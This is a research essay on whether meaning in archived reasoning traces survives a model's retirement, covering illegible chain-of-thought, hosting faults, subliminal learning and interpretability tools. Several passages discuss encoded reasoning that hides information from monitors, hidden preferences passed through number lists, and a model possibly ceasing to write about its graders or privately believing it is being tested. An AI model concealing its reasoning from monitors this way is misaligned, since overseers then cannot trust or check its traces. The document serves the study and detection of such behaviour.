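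### Three explanations for the garbled text

Jose considered three explanations, each with different consequences for someone reading an archive.

The garbling may be a meaningless by-product of unstable training, in which case a later reader can skip it without losing anything. Jose thought this explanation was too simple because of the truncation result, although he allowed that a few useful words might be scattered among useless ones.

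The garbled text may instead be what Jose calls vestigial reasoning. Because training reinforces every token in a successful attempt, the model might come to depend on some tokens that merely came before a useful step, even though they express nothing. Jose favoured this explanation, but Caleb Biddulph, who coined the term, objected that he had meant tokens with no use at all. Biddulph suggested that removing such tokens might simply confuse a model used to seeing them.

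Finally, the model may have learned to pack information into an efficient private code. A reader with enough traces might eventually decode it, as people have decoded some forgotten scripts, but probably couldn't decode an isolated trace. Jose thought such a code unlikely, since if it worked better than ordinary language, attempts with garbled reasoning should have been more successful.

### Problems with the scores

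These findings all depend on the scores, and a language model may give a bad score to text that a suitable reader would understand. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, published in April 2026, describes how hard it was to reproduce illegible reasoning in models with published weights and discusses the limits of using a language model as a judge. Its author said in a comment on Jose's post that the R1 result was hard to reproduce and that different graders gave rather different scores. Some seemed to mark a trace down for containing Chinese, even where the Chinese made sense in context.

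A grader that does this treats words a reader could look up as if they were garbled text, and it can do the same with technical notation. In a later run of the R1 test, GPT-4o gave one trace a middling score of 5, partly because its SMILES notation might confuse readers who didn't know it. SMILES is a standard way of writing a molecule as a line of letters and symbols, and a chemist would have no trouble reading it.

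The same author gave QwQ complete traces and measured how often it then answered correctly. Traces that GPT-4o rated less legible led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for length. Longer traces contain more work and also tend to have more illegible text.

Jose has since acknowledged feedback that his grader made some reasoning seem illegible when it was only hard to follow. He thought the way some of the models had been run was a bigger problem.

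### When the host causes the noise

DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, so many companies can serve the model (run it for users) on their own computers and sell access to it. Each company chooses the software, hardware, numerical precision and default settings. A fault in serving can change what the model writes even if the weights are intact.

Nostalgebraist suspected such a fault because the garbled R1 traces looked like what he called "token soup", words and fragments picked almost at random from the model's entire vocabulary. He had seen R1 produce this on badly configured servers, sometimes in its answers as well as its reasoning. O3's strange passages, by contrast, kept repeating the same few words.

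Jose had reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, and his requests had gone to a host called Targon. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions, three times each, using a host called Novita. No trace from Novita scored above 5. By his count, about 20% of the Targon traces had scored 7 or more. (The paper gives 29.4%, a difference he couldn't explain.)

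| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's run) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (later run) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

The difference was greatest on the questions with the least legible original traces. Where Targon's traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This suggests that the gibberish was not a sophisticated way of reasoning.

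Nobody has identified the fault. Both hosts seem to have stored the weights as 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, so lower precision alone can't explain the gap. Nostalgebraist couldn't compare either host with DeepSeek's own service because the company no longer offered R1. Neither of the hosts listed in Jose's settings still offered it through OpenRouter. The test was possible only because DeepSeek had published the weights and another company was still serving them.

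In his reply, Jose wrote that his paper did not properly support some of its claims and that he should have tested each host's accuracy before trusting its output. He still found the evidence that models make some use of illegible text interesting, and he suspected that the choice of host affected the Qwen results less, though he wasn't confident. QwQ is a Qwen model, so the truncation test and the correlation both depend on whether he is right. Both are worth repeating on a host whose accuracy has been tested.

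The correction was possible because the log of individual requests had been saved. Jose's settings for the run allowed two hosts, and only the log showed that every request had gone to Targon. Another of his R1 runs has no record of which host was used. If only garbled text from that run survived, a later reader could not connect it with a faulty server.

Faults on a developer's own servers can also garble text. In August 2025, a configuration error on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Users who asked questions in English sometimes found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, such as สวัสดี, the Thai for "hello" (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). The error affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. It did not affect the same models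 on other companies' platforms.

That notice gives a reader good reason to ignore an unexplained Thai greeting in an Opus 4.1 reply of 27 August 2025, provided the file shows that the request went directly to Anthropic. The notice would not explain the greeting if the request had gone through Amazon Bedrock. A reader could not find the fault from the weights alone, because it was in the software around them.

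A separate fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration because parts of the system compared probabilities at different levels of numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. Fixing it exposed an error in the software that compiled the model's code for the chips. The effects of that error varied with factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Someone trying to reproduce an odd reply decades later would need the exact software version and might still fail.

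### Sampling settings

A sound server can also produce noise if its settings allow unlikely tokens through. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable token. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *s*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose a sensible word is 1,000 times as likely as a particular nonsensical one at a temperature of 1. At 1.5, it is only 100 times as likely, and at 0.5 it is a million times as likely. Jose recalled that low temperatures made illegible traces less common. In training, the experiments in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* used temperatures from 0.9 to 1.5.

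Another common setting, top-p, limits the software's choice to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a given total probability. Anthropic typically uses 0.99 or 0.999. Each remaining token is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them. If together they had a 0.1% chance of being chosen at each step and nothing excluded them, a 10,000-token trace would contain about ten. The model would then continue from text that includes these tokens, so one stray token can lead to more.

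Saved sampling settings, which take up only a few dozen characters, help a reader judge whether an odd word is meaningful. If the temperature was 1.5 and there was no top-p limit, the reader should be slow to look for meaning in an isolated odd word. The same word deserves more attention if the temperature was low and the top-p limit strict, because the model must have assigned it a fairly high probability.

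### Token numbers and decoded text

A model produces token numbers, and separate software converts them into text. Most archives keep only the text, which can lose information.

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, often written as two hexadecimal digits. In UTF-8, the usual standard, an English letter takes one byte and a common Chinese character takes three. Many models' vocabularies include tokens that hold only part of a character. Suppose token 7001 in one vocabulary stands for the bytes E8 BF, 7002 for 91, 7003 for 9C and 7004 for E5 9B.

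| Token numbers | Bytes | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| 7001, 7002 | E8 BF 91 | 近 ("near") |
| 7001, 7003 | E8 BF 9C | 远 ("far") |
| 7001, then an English word | E8 BF | � and the English word |
| 7004, then an English word | E5 9B | � and the English word |

The symbol � is a standard replacement for bytes that don't form a complete character. It is the same in the last two rows even though the model wrote different tokens. Only a reader with the token numbers would know that the first fragment could have become "near" or "far" but not 因 ("because"), which starts with E5 9B.

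Careless software can damage text that was complete. Some programs decode each token as soon as it arrives, so they can display the reply while the model is still writing. If such a program handled each token separately, it would convert both "near" and "far" to ��, and a clear trace would look like gibberish. Someone with the token numbers could restore every character, but without them a reader could only guess from the context, even with the help of a dictionary or a reader model.

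Decoding can also hide how the model divided words into tokens. The model might write "watchers" as one token or as "watch" followed by "ers", and the text would be identical. This makes no difference to readers, but software that converts the text back into tokens may divide it differently. Anyone who later runs the trace through the original weights would then be giving the model a different input from the one it originally had.

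Token numbers are useless without the list of what each one stands for. That list is usually only a few megabytes, far smaller than the weights, and developers who publish weights normally publish it too. Customers of closed models generally receive decoded text, so for those models the developer would have to save the numbers.

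## Meaning that exists only for the model that wrote the trace

A trace might contain meaning that only the original model could recover, even if an archive preserved the trace with its exact token IDs and someone had compiled a glossary of the model's private words.

A thought experiment helps separate meaning that exists only for one model from the problems a glossary can solve. Two models with different weights, A and B, each advise a hospital, and both write "Normal blood test, no scan, review in six weeks." The two records make the same claims about the patient, so a reviewer who wants the stated reasons can treat them as interchangeable. But they are evidence of different events, since A may have based its advice on a remark in the referral letter and B on the blood test. The sentence would also produce different activations in A than in B. Even so, two doctors can write the same sentence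 for different reasons and mean the same thing by it, and there is no obvious reason to treat models differently.

Suppose both traces continue with "watchers might check", but A uses "watchers" for its grader and B uses it for programs that monitor files. The records then mean different things. A glossary for each model would explain the difference, and once the glossaries are written, readers can use them without the weights.

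A trace has model-dependent meaning in the strict sense only if the model that wrote it, or a closely related one, responds to something in the text that other readers don't respond to, even when they have the same prompt and glossary. A model can respond without understanding, because text can change what a model does without giving it any information it could report.

### Text that sets off a computation

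Each token gives a model another pass through its layers, so a model could in principle reach a better answer by writing a row of dots than by writing nothing. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose favoured a similar explanation for garbled text, that the odd tokens may trigger passes in which reasoning happens.

Jose also cited research in which reinforcement learning sometimes worked better when it ignored the 80% of tokens the model was most certain about. The tokens that mattered most tended to connect one line of reasoning to another. Strong training might therefore focus on these few tokens and neglect the text around them, which would leave a later reader with the transitions and little in between.

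*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways a trace can mislead people who monitor it. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model works backwards from an answer to a plausible explanation. In internalised reasoning, the model replaces explicit steps with work it does not write out. In encoded reasoning, the model conceals information in text that seems readable, so this is the only one of the three that gives a later reader anything to decode.

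Some tokens may do nothing, which Caleb Biddulph calls "vestigial reasoning". His example in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a chat model with 7 billion weights to decide on loan applications. They rewarded it for following a simple rule, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality but rarely gave nationality as a reason in its traces.

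When Biddulph had Arditi make the model answer without a trace, its performance fell from 99.5% to 81.3%. Biddulph thinks the new format confused the model, but the drop could also mean that the trace helped the model answer, perhaps just by giving it more forward passes.

Jose never ran the retraining experiment, but it could help settle such cases for garbled traces, especially with Biddulph's suggested variation of replacing the illegible tokens with dots instead of deleting them. If the retrained model did as well as before without the tokens, they were probably vestigial. If it needed the dots, the tokens had been giving the model extra time to compute. If neither version worked, the particular tokens probably mattered. Jose's truncation test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

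Biddulph allows that some vestigial text may once have been useful, so it might hint at how the model reasoned earlier in training. If the tokens gave the model more time to compute, the information missing from the archive was in the activations, which the system discarded long before the model was retired.

### Owls in a list of numbers

The clearest evidence that text can affect one model and not another comes from training experiments. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), which later appeared in *Nature* under another title, reported the effect. Its best-known experiment, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026), starts with a "teacher" model told to love owls. The teacher continues lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. The researchers discard replies that contain anything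 other than correctly formatted numbers.

They then fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model and never sees the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

Feng and colleagues repeated this with a teacher that loved cats and 25,800 lists. A student that trained only a very small set of added weights named the cat 87% of the time, while one that adjusted all its weights did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the student that adjusted all its weights also acquired the preference strongly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning traces. It could therefore in principle affect archived reasoning traces.

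Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models that started from different weights. Their mathematical analysis suggests that transfer depends on the two models sharing initial weights. When a student starts from the teacher's initial weights, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with owls.

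Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations. They calculated the teacher's vector as

*v* = the average, over prompts *x*, of *h*(owl instruction, *x*) − *h*(neutral instruction, *x*)

where *h* is the model's activations. Adding *v* makes the model favour owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways peculiar to that model. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector, and the liking for owls comes with it. Removing the change along the student's vector eliminated more than half of the trait-related behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves part of the effect unexplained.

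Without any further training, they also measured how well Qwen and OLMo, two model families with published weights, could predict number lists written under various instructions, with and without the matching vector. Each model's vectors helped it predict its own lists, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's. This is close to model-dependent meaning in the strict sense, because both models had the same numbers and only the one that wrote them predicted them better with its own vector for the trait.

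Later experiments blur the boundary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number lists and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student trained on an unbiased model's lists did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
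|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia models, and the increase is in the probability of naming the animal. Transfer therefore does not strictly require shared starting weights, but it is usually much weaker without them. Tang and colleagues warn that their strongest cross-model results for Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general use of language. Preferences transferred more readily between models when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which an ordinary archive does not record.

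Some of the signal is visible without either model. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A reader could therefore find, by counting, that a teacher overuses certain numbers, but not that the pattern goes with an animal. If somebody had recorded, before the model was retired, which frequencies go with which animal, a later reader could look the pattern up, at least for models like Pythia.

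When a hidden preference passes easily between different models, the text may contain ordinary clues to it. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions and the researchers filter out references to the thing it likes. The preference can still pass to a different model. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered answers, which people could often identify by reading them.

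### Why learning from the numbers is not reading them

The student needs thousands of examples, and its weights change as it learns from them. Afterwards it tends to name owls, which is different from knowing that its teacher liked them. A person who reads "the cat is asleep" learns something from that one sentence and can repeat it, but the experiments do not show that a model can read a single list and report the teacher's favourite animal.

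The result can also be approximate. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, mention that some students of wolf-loving teachers chose the wolverine, and that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. Someone who tried to decode an old archive by training a copy of the model on it could likewise mistake a similar trait for the original.

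Even with the right weights, a trace might not be readable without its original context. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using an opening instruction that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. In one setup, "wolf" appeared in 97.9% of its answers when the same instruction was present, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. They concluded that this transfer of a preference, called subliminal learning, is an artefact of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this because they found the effect without LoRA when they used enough data, but their finding does not contradict the dependence on context.

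An archive could lose a faint clue to a model's preferences or instructions. If the file includes the instructions, the reader doesn't need the clue. A bias acquired in training would be harder to detect, but someone with the weights could investigate it more directly by questioning the model than by searching old text. A hospital file with one trace also contains far less material than the thousands of lists in these experiments.

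### A synonym that works on machines

A word can also affect models in ways people would not expect from its dictionary meaning. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* describes an example that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) came across while teaching new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They left all the existing weights unchanged and added one new word, represented by its own list of numbers. They adjusted only those numbers until requests that used the word to describe the desired answer produced single-sentence replies.

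When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack". They added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemma answered one such request, for a tiramisu recipe, by listing mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity.

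"Lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a model that had never encountered the new word, cutting its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may have learned from similar text, so this does not show that "lack" would work on every model. The researchers describe the experiment as informal. English speakers might also guess that a "lack answer" leaves something out, so people may partly understand the synonym.

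Some of the other synonyms seem to result from the training method. The new word for short answers started with the same numbers as "accurate", which may be why Gemma listed "exact" and "precise" among its synonyms, although both did shorten the replies.

Descriptions reproduced the new words' effect on Gemma better than single synonyms did. The researchers asked Gemma a series of questions about each new word and had a Gemini model condense the answers into an instruction in ordinary English. In a check they call plug-in evaluation, they then replaced the word with this instruction to see whether Gemma behaved the same way. Across seven kinds of answer, the new words moved Gemma an average of 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. The instructions moved it 83% of the way, and the best single synonyms moved it 39%.

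This is encouraging for an archive. While a model is in service, its developer can ask it what an odd word does, test the explanation and save the result. A later reader who finds "lack: asks for a short answer" in a glossary no longer needs Gemma to understand the word, so its meaning does not strictly depend on the model. Without such an entry, a reader could still discover the effect by trying the word on Gemini.

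It is less clear how much this applies to reasoning traces, because Hewitt and colleagues put the new words in prompts and did not allow Gemma to write them. They showed that an ordinary word can affect a model in unexpected ways, but not that models use such words to reason.

### Meaning that readers supply themselves

The opposite worry is that people read a meaning into a trace that it never had. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested one version of this worry with small models and artificial school mathematics problems. One of the researchers, Subbarao Kambhampati, also worked on the study that produced the Hasratyan example, so the two papers are not independent.

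In one problem, a solver has to calculate the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees. A correct trace gives each quantity a letter and computes it from earlier ones. The program that generates the problems records which quantities depend on which, so another program can check that every letter has a definition, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

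The researchers trained models with 124 million weights on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. Some models learned from correct traces, others from traces whose opening sentences had their tokens scrambled, and others from traces that belonged to a different problem.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
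|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

None of the models trained on scrambled or mismatched traces wrote a trace that passed the check, but the one with 10% scrambling was about as accurate as the model trained on correct traces. A program that always answered zero would get about 15% right.

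A trace can evidently help a model without being a valid argument, but the help may not have come from the unreadable part, since only the opening was scrambled. In the salt marsh example, the jumble replaces the steps that define *w* and *A*, but the remaining text includes "*Q* = *A* = 21" and "*m* = *Q* + *w* = 21 + 18 = 16" (the problems count from 0 to 22 and then start again). A reader can recover both missing values from those two lines, but not the order in which the model worked them out. Models trained on fully scrambled traces did worse than models with no trace at all, partly because they often failed to stop writing on the longer problems.

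The mismatched traces offer even less evidence of a private code. The model that wrote them got 81.7% of the familiar problems right, but the model with no trace did slightly better. The model that wrote the traces seems to have solved the short problems without their help, while writing out an unrelated calculation. A later reader with only the trace might follow every line and never realise that it belonged to another question.

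The model trained only on correct traces also produced invalid ones. Among its correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20, and 31.6% on those with 23. At 23 operations, slightly more than half of the invalid traces had sound arithmetic and grammar and failed only when the program compared them with the original problem. Most of the others did not parse. The program would reject a step that used *A* instead of *Q* even if both equalled 21, so "invalid" covers small slips as well as arguments that make no sense.

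Readers of an old trace may also mistake a habit the model copied from its training examples for a decision. Models trained on correct traces almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning. But those training traces never contained unnecessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its own traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% with the original training traces.

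Puduppully and colleagues say that an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. They also say that they did not measure whether traces were faithful or whether a safety monitor could use them, and that their models are too small and artificial to support direct conclusions about the most advanced systems. They mention the METR inquiry as an example of people interpreting traces, but their experiments do not show that METR misread the agents' motives. Those agents wrote about actions that the investigators could often compare with other records.

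### Lost at retirement, or never in the text

Someone who finds "PHÂN Laoboot" in a DeepSeek-R1 trace in 2050 will not be able to tell from the phrase alone why it makes no sense. If the phrase triggered useful computation, only the model's weights could reproduce that computation, because the archive holds just the text. If it was vestigial or the product of a faulty server, there is no message to recover, even by running the model.

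If a readable trace doesn't support its answer, having the model's weights would not make it a valid argument. The weights could help a researcher find out how the model reached the answer, for example by deleting sentences from the trace and resampling the rest, but the results would be new evidence about the model.

None of these studies has found a passage in an ordinary reasoning trace that states something only the model that wrote it can understand. The number lists come closest, but they carry a bias that shows up after training on thousands of examples. Archivists still have reason to keep the odd passages, because text takes up little space and nobody can yet reliably tell useful tokens from useless ones. Labeling these passages "no known meaning", with a note of any tests run while the model was available, would be more accurate than "meaning lost when the model was retired", which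 claims too much.

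## What a later reader can do with the retired model's weights

A reader with a trace and a working copy of the retired model's weights can recompute the activations that the system discarded, have the model continue from an altered version of the trace, ask it questions, and test whether it wrote the trace. Recomputing the activations recovers part of the original run, while new text from the model only shows how it tends to behave.

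### Replaying the trace

To replay a trace, the reader gives the model the original prompt and the complete trace as a single input. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary without generating new text, and the reader records the probability of the token that appears there in the trace.

Replay doesn't require the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices when it picks tokens. The record already contains the tokens it picked.

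The probabilities help a reader interpret odd words. If a replay of "watchers might check" shows that the model gave "watchers" a probability of 60% at that point, the word was a habit. If the probability was 0.01%, the word was probably an accident of sampling. If "graders" came second with 25% and "inspectors" had almost no chance, that would favour the private sense of "watchers", although words that could fill the same gap are not always synonyms.

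Replay might also help to repair damaged text. If faulty software has turned a Chinese character into ��, the reader can try, for example, the characters for "near" and "far" and see which one makes the surrounding text more probable under the model. This gives only odds on the missing character, whereas the token numbers would have identified it exactly.

A replay also recomputes the activations at every layer for every token. They will be nearly the same as the originals if the input is identical and complete.

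### Finding out which sentences mattered

To learn which parts of a trace affected the outcome, the reader has to change something and run the model again. In early tests of faithfulness, Lanham and colleagues (2023) stopped a trace partway and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer halfway through as it did at the end, the second half probably made little difference.

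Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Thought Anchors* that interrupting the model can miss a sentence's effect on the answer, because that effect may come through steps the model has not yet written. They let the model finish instead. They used a 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten hard mathematics problems.

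For each sentence *S*ᵢ, they cut the trace just before it and had the model continue 100 times, writing some other sentence *T*ᵢ in its place. They set aside the continuations in which *T*ᵢ meant much the same as *S*ᵢ. They then compared the final answers with those the model reached when *S*ᵢ stayed in:

importance(*S*ᵢ) = *D*( *p*(answer | *T*ᵢ in place of *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*ᵢ kept) )

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Sullivan and Koller used for language drift. A score of zero means the sentence made no difference to the answers.

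One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model was at first likely to answer 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and after that its continuations were far more likely to reach 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 did not reveal this shift at all, because it had not yet done the conversion.

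Across the 20 traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important by this measure than calculations, but calculations ranked highest when answers were forced. Two reviewers using different tests on the same trace could therefore disagree about which sentence was decisive.

*Thought Branches* (2025) reports that after a sentence is deleted, models often write the same idea again later. If a reviewer removes "normal blood test" from the hospital trace, the model may mention the test again two sentences on because the result is still in the patient's file, which makes the deleted sentence look unimportant. *Thought Branches* adds a stricter measure that counts only continuations where the idea never comes back.

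A reviewer can edit the prompt as well as the trace. Suppose that with the original file, 97 of 100 continuations advise against a scan. If the reviewer changes the blood test result to abnormal, 92 of 100 recommend one. If the reviewer instead removes the remark in the referral letter, 96 of 100 still advise against it. This is good evidence that the blood test mattered and the remark did not, which is more than the hospital could learn from the text.

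The method is less useful when the outcome was never in doubt. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and looked only at the part of each trace before the answer had settled. If a model would have given the same advice whatever it wrote, every sentence will score close to zero, and the reviewer will have to look for the reason for that advice in the prompt or the model's training.

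This analysis also takes a lot of compute. The average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 continuations for each sentence makes 14,400 in total. If each is half as long as the trace, the model has to generate about 30 million tokens to analyze one trace.

Agents present a further difficulty because their continuations contain commands that need responses. To find out whether HPIM would have behaved worse in other circumstances, an investigator would need its weights and a convincing imitation of the exercises, the message board and Hugging Face's servers.

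Bogdan and colleagues tried a test that takes less compute than resampling because it needs only a replay. Later tokens draw on earlier ones through attention. The researchers blocked attention to one chosen sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the tokens after it changed. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling (the average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). The researchers also warn that blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

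### Reading content that the trace leaves out

Several tools turn activations into words. A later reader could use them on a replayed trace to look for things the model computed but did not write.

The simplest method is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the activations from a middle layer and passes them straight to the last step of the model, which normally converts the top layer's activations into token probabilities. This gives a rough idea of which token the model is likely to output.

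In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tried the lens on a model they had trained to reason in ROT-13. This cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". One question described Sally Ride only as America's first woman in space and asked for the capital of her birth state. The model reasoned in cipher and answered in English.

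Around layer 58, the lens tended to show the English word just as the model was writing the enciphered one. A small Llama model turned the string of English words into readable paragraphs, and a larger one compared these with the deciphered trace. The reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and higher still when the researchers kept only the words the lens gave a high probability.

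ROT-13 is easy to undo by hand, but the method made no use of the cipher. That matters for an archive because nobody has a key to text like "PHÂN Laoboot". The result may not carry over to such text, though. The model had learned from enciphered copies of English reasoning, and Fang and Marks acknowledge that this may have left English largely intact in its middle layers. If a code arose during reinforcement learning instead, those layers might contain no English.

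An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested oracles on Gemma models that had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. In another test, a Llama model followed hidden instructions in an encoded form, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier tool of that kind.

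These figures show that activations can contain information the text does not, but the figures are too low for a reviewer to rely on a single answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight replies agree. In the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer that met the threshold.

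An oracle's correct answers can also be less impressive than they look, because the activations contain a good deal of information about the nearby text, and the oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. Bauer and colleagues say that in many settings a person can learn the same thing by reading the trace. They expect oracles to be most valuable where a model does a lot of computation between tokens. In an archive, oracles would therefore add more to a clipped trace like Astra's than to a long one in which the model writes out all its reasoning.

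Anthropic's researchers have built a tool that needs no prepared questions and answers about activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model. One copy, *V*, learns to describe an activation *h* in words, and the other, *R*, learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces the average of

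‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. A description can only help *R* if it contains information about *h*, though nothing in this formula requires the description to be true as ordinary English.

The researchers used the tool to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. A later reader with only the text would see the switch but could only guess at the cause. To confirm it as the researchers did, the reader would need the weights and some of the training data.

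The tool also found signs that Claude believed it was in a test when it had not said so. Nobody can check these signs against the model's real beliefs, but the tool found them more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya left open whether the released o3 stopped reasoning about its graders or only stopped writing about them, and a tool of this kind might help answer that question.

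The descriptions usually get the theme right but are unreliable in their details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Bownds (2026) writes in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how each activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that these reportable contents lie in a band of middle layers.

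Much of the discussion of that paper concerns consciousness, which a reviewer of old records can ignore. The paper is useful to the reviewer because it offers a way to list what the model was ready to say at each point in a trace but didn't. Such a list could show that a rejected option was at least present, though a concept can be ready for use without influencing the decision.

The reader needs the weights to build most of these tools as well as to recompute the activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from the model it would explain, or from that model's parent. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that such explainers usually work better when they start as copies of the model they explain than as copies of another model.

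### Asking the model about its own words

The reader can also ask the old model what it meant by "watchers". The question works best directly after the replayed trace, with all the original tokens before it, because the model can then draw on the recomputed activations. If the reader pastes the trace into a new conversation as a quotation, the activations will be different, and the model will be closer to the position of any other reader.

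Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from "privileged access" to its own workings. They usually test this by giving a second model the same outside evidence and comparing how well the two models explain or predict the first.

Some results suggest that the original model is better than other models at explaining itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe three aspects of a target model's internal processing. The target described itself better than other models did, even when they were more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. A third model predicted the first model's behaviour better from the original explanation. This was also true of the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning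 trace that could have given them an advantage.

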